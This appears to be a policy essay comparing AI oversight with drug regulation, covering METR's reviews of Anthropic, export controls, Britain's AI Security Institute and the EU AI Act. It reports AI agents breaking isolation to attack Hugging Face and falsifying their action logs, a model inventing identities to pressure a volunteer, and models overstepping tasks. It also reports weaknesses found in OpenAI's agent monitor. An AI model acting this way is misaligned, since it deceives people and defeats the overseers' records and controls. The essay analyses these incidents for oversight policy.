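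Such tests can produce evidence that is not in any company's files. In one run by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real volunteer into approving malicious code for a software project. Anthropic disclosed this, and the institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to monitor its own agents, and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified that.

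A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which no pill can do.

AI evaluators have no agreed list of tests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to pass. Drug reviewers know that a dossier without rabbit studies is incomplete, but AI evaluators have to work out what evidence is missing for each model.

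### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR reviews parts of them. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. The FDA had made a similar complaint about the testimonials in Merrell's thalidomide file, and in both cases reviewers could find the problem by reading carefully.

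The next disagreement depended on METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August report. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", meaning that research was moving less than twice as fast as it would without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

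METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the level of acceleration that Anthropic treats as an early warning.

METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed very little about the number. METR complained that the public wording made the acceleration look smaller than the private figures did, which only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. Merrell withheld information about nerve damage from its reviewer, whereas Anthropic gave METR the private figures but left them out of the public report.

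METR's review came 113 days after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was by then improving its models at twice the old rate, as METR estimated, it made more than seven months of progress at the old pace during those 113 days. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's review influenced the decision.

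### What METR saw and readers could not

METR's broader study of the acceleration ran from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

| Evidence | METR | Readers of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | Saw them | Got a combined score and METR's analysis of it |
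| About fifteen interviews with staff | Held them | Got some of the remarks |
| Intermediate measures of training, and estimates of progress from better methods | Saw them | Got nothing specific |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Saw them | Got nothing specific |
| Split of computing power between safety work and making models more capable | Reached no conclusion, because Anthropic dropped the planned check | Got nothing |

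METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Before starting the assessment, METR had secured the right to say so.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, that would put AI's own contribution at about 1.8 times, so Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2"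 may have been true but not very informative.

Outsiders can dispute only the evidence they can see. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where computing means the machines that run experiments. If labour and computing both double, progress doubles (2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2), and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the extra labour may come from hiring, which would lower AI's share further, and Tadepalli puts that share below 50 percent. AI's share depends largely on whether AI should get credit for computers that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers more productive. METR may have had relevant data, but readers do not.

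Because the FDA had posted the Vioxx trial data online, the Therapeutics Initiative in Canada could show that the drug did more harm than good. Nobody can do the same with METR's evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, the company's head in Britain, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explained that the missing details could help other developers go faster, and accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

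The commercial argument is serious, because publishing a method for faster progress could make the danger worse. But a committee could still read the report in private, as drug regulators routinely read trade secrets about manufacturing.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work. METR is therefore less financially dependent on the company it reviews than TÜV Rheinland, which earned fees from the breast implant maker it audited. But it has a similar weakness, because a company that dislikes its conclusions can decline to invite it back. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself said it could lose future access for criticising redactions.

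### Investigating a break-in afterwards

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to check how they got them, a check OpenAI had never built.

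Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August, and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps.

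That is far more detail than Lenz had about thalidomide in 1961, and it came within weeks. But OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could cover, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own systems. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR reports no important redactions beyond those it noted. Across METR's work in 2026, the most heavily redacted evidence was the evidence most useful to competitors.

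Some agents had also interfered with the evidence by making the record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such substitutions, all small, in roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated. In Merrell's case, staff falsified the animal data, whereas here the systems being tested altered the records themselves. Three people could not read all the records, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. The three used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. This would count against the review under Ghanem and Al-Bander's audit framework, since the auditor and the audited system may have shared components.

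The attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, before any outside body would have had to approve anything. Merrell's samples also reached pregnant women while the FDA was still withholding approval of the drug.

METR has since described what a full investigation into causes would need. According to The Decoder, these needs include the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data to see how often similar things had happened there.

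### Reporting harms from AI

No AI body has anything like VigiBase, the global database of drug side effects, but the first requirements to report AI incidents are in place. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and lets the public report them too.

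Most drug reports begin with a doctor, pharmacist or patient who does not work for the company. With AI, the developer holds the records and is often the only one who could notice a problem. The public sometimes finds out through the press. For example, Axios reported that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia during an internal project, and Anthropic confirmed it. Reports also depend on somebody suspecting the product, so AI incident reports will probably have the same bias as drug reports. People will report a break-in, but they are unlikely to blame a chatbot for a slightly worse decision they might have made anyway.

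Developers could work out how common a harm is by counting how often people used a model and searching the records for similar behaviour. VigiBase cannot show how common a drug's harms are. If developers had to report that rate along with each incident, regulators would have better figures than they get from most drug reports.

### No country without the product

Thalidomide was not sold in American pharmacies, which gave doctors a comparison group. Weicker did not use this comparison only because he believed the drug was on sale there. Developers often release an AI model in most countries on the same day, so a harm that develops slowly may appear everywhere at once, leaving no unexposed population for comparison.

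A few gaps in availability remain. American developers do not offer their models in China, for example, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after a ruling by the data protection authority. But people can get around such blocks with software that hides their location, and four weeks is too short to show most harms. A country that refused a model could show something about harms to users, such as dependence on a chatbot, but it would be a poor comparison for harms to other people. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without needing its permission, and a model can also attack targets in a country that bans it.

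The same problem affected METR's estimate. Every leading developer now uses AI in its research, so METR had no similar company without AI to compare with Anthropic and used Anthropic's own past instead. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

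Randomized experiments can measure AI's effects without comparing countries. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. That figure is out of date because the tools have improved so much, but the method would work for other effects of AI. Developers can go further by giving a new version to a random share of users and comparing them with the rest. Users without the new version would be a better comparison group than East Germany was for thalidomide, but the developer would own the data.

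## What AI oversight bodies can refuse, compel or delay

An evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous can do little unless some authority can keep it off the market. Britain, the United States and the European Union require drug companies to get approval before selling a medicine, but they do not require the same of AI developers before releasing a model. They can act in other ways, mostly after release.

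| Where | Who can stop a model | On what ground | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not the AI Security Institute, which can only test and advise | None | Never |
| United States | The Commerce Department, by requiring an export licence | National security, though lawyers dispute the legal basis | After release, in the one case so far |
| European Union | The European Commission | A breach of the AI Act or a serious risk across the EU | After release |
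| Italy | The data protection authority | A breach of privacy law | After release |

### The American framework

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to show the government their strongest models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", who receive it first. By its own terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

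An earlier draft of the executive order on government review of AI models allowed 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the testing framework by their August deadline and that taking part is voluntary.

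In 1960, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, and an objection stopped the countdown. Under the 2026 order, the developer can release the model after the 30 days, whatever the testers find. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that is dangerous in another way could pass.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch an error. She adds that there are no published criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner. She wants federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, to check the assessments. That would add a second judgement but take some extra time.

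### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to stop two models. An official told Axios that it had asked Anthropic to pause the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another company had claimed that it could get around the safeguards on Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

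The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no case to compare with its account. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the freeze caught a real danger or was a false rejection.

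The directive's legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

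The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. These included giving federal authorities its frontier models before release, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The executive order had described that access as voluntary.

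The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. By July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. In the same story, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true, because a company that has seen a competitor's product switched off may comply without being formally refused permission.

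The government's power to compel reports is just as unclear. In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that companies must report and fix such incidents but named no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

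### Britain waits its turn

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and giving it one would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Until September 2026 the leading developers had generally cooperated. Anthropic gave the institute an early version of Mythos in April, and the institute helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched.

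On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. It had let similar American organisations test the model but, for the first time, had excluded the British institute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI was still cooperating with the institute, which had tested GPT-6 Astra days before news of the exclusion came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

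On 24 September, Politico explained why, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

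Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. OpenAI's response is less clear. Two days before Politico's story, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the reports as meaning that the institute would not get these models, but OpenAI declined to comment.

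*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that Washington was again allowing developers to share unreleased models with Britain. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this behind the scenes, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least 40 days, counting from launch. By December the institute was testing new models again. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

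Butcher calls the September request an order, while the other reporters write "asked". The difference matters less than usual. In June the same government had sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to let any foreigner, including British testers, use two of its models. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect that refusing the September request could bring a similar letter.

The episode shows that a second review has less power when it depends on goodwill. Merrell sent the FDA its thalidomide file because it could not legally sell the drug in American pharmacies otherwise. Anthropic could launch Mythos 5.1 without the British institute, so it faced only some criticism for skipping the tests. The institute did have something to add, since its tests of Mythos 5 had shown the model inventing identities to pressure a volunteer.

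If British testers start only after American testers have used their full 30 days, trusted partners will already have the model, unless the developer chooses to wait. British testers could still warn the public and other governments, but they could no longer influence the first release.

Narayan's response in October did not include a power to demand models. According to Butcher, planned changes to a cybersecurity bill would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches.

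### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, examine the model itself. If it finds a breach or a serious risk across the EU, it can require the developer to make changes, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also penalise a developer for refusing it access to a model, which Britain cannot do.

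Before release, the developer of a very powerful model only has to notify the Commission. That is closer to registration than to approval.

European access also depended on the US government. The Commission had just gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the June letter arrived, and it had to work out what the letter meant for EU citizens, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a developer in that position, but the developer would then have to choose which government to disobey.

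The first cases will probably concern the break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

Some lawyers say the AI Act does not cover these incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had intended its agents to stay in a closed environment, but the incident involved Hugging Face's real servers. The dispute may therefore depend on whether "real-world" describes the test a company planned or the one that took place. It may also depend on whether the company was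 already selling the model when it ran the test.

### Italy acts alone

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then added a fuller privacy notice, a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company contested.

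In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The order covered the app and the website, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them elsewhere, so the authority could not remove the product as a drug regulator can.

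These were real second reviews by authorities with the power to refuse, and the first led to changes that also reached users in other European countries. But they were mostly about data handling, and privacy law gives an authority no grounds to stop a model for being good at hacking.

Italy could act alone partly because neither company had a main office in the EU at the time. Under European privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office takes the lead. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users in February 2024, and Ireland's authority then took the lead.

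### Approval before release

OpenAI, rather than a regulator, stopped the only leading model known to have failed its safety tests in the autumn of 2026. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards on alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

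This is good evidence for voluntary testing. Developers know their models best, and they may show more to outsiders who can't use it to block a release. Compulsory approval would also need a standard to judge models against, and evaluators have not agreed on one. The standard could also be set far too high. Anthropic argued that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards were enough to recall it, nearly all new releases by all leading developers would stop.

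Delay also does more harm when products change quickly. Fable 5 was on the market by June 2026. A six-month review, the short end of the FDA's usual range, would have ended around December, after Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Meanwhile, defenders would have gone without tools that find flaws in their software. A critic quoted by The Irish Times made this objection to the June freeze, which cut off allied governments when they were supposed to be using the models for defence.

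Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers release 50 models, one of them is dangerous, and reviewers would recognise it half the time. Holding every model for a month would lose 50 months of use and prevent, on average, half a disaster, so the hold is worthwhile only if the disaster would be worse than losing 100 months of use. Supporters of such a hold think some AI disasters would be far worse than that. Opponents doubt that one model in 50 is so dangerous, or that reviewers would spot it. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and the same calculation is very uncertain even for drugs, which have decades of records.

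The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants compulsory testing because an institute that relies on voluntary testing "has no teeth", The Next Web reports. The MER/29 case supports him better than the thalidomide case does, because Merrell's staff kept quiet about MER/29's side effects for fear of trouble in Washington. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is little evidence of what a less careful company would do, or what OpenAI itself would do if it were losing to a competitor.

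An AI reviewer could refuse to pass a file that contained no evidence on some serious risk, even if there were no settled test for that risk. The FDA had no standard test for birth defects in 1961, but it could still object that Merrell had no data on early pregnancy.

The June freeze supports arguments both for and against compulsory clearance. It shows how a government might abuse the power to block releases, since officials acted on evidence that they did not publish. But the president had just ruled out compulsory clearance, and without it in law, Anthropic had no published criteria to meet and no hearing. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

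A model that runs on its developer's computers is much easier to recall than a drug. Anthropic moved to switch off two models on the day it received the letter, whereas Merrell took 232 days after the news from Germany to report that it had recalled its thalidomide samples. An authority that can stop a model within hours has less need to review it before release. This argument fails for models that people can download, because nobody can recall them, and for harms that are complete before anyone notices them.

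A smaller step would be a law requiring developers to give a public tester each major model, say, 30 days before release, without letting the tester block the release. This would have prevented Britain's exclusion in September unless Washington had actually forbidden the transfer, and developers already accept a similar delay under the American framework. But if a developer ignored a warning, the tester's only recourse would be publicity.

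An approval requirement that applied only at release would not cover tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Congress tried to close a similar gap for drugs in 1962. To do the same for AI, a law would have to cover what developers do with unreleased models on their own computers, which some lawyers say the AI Act does not.
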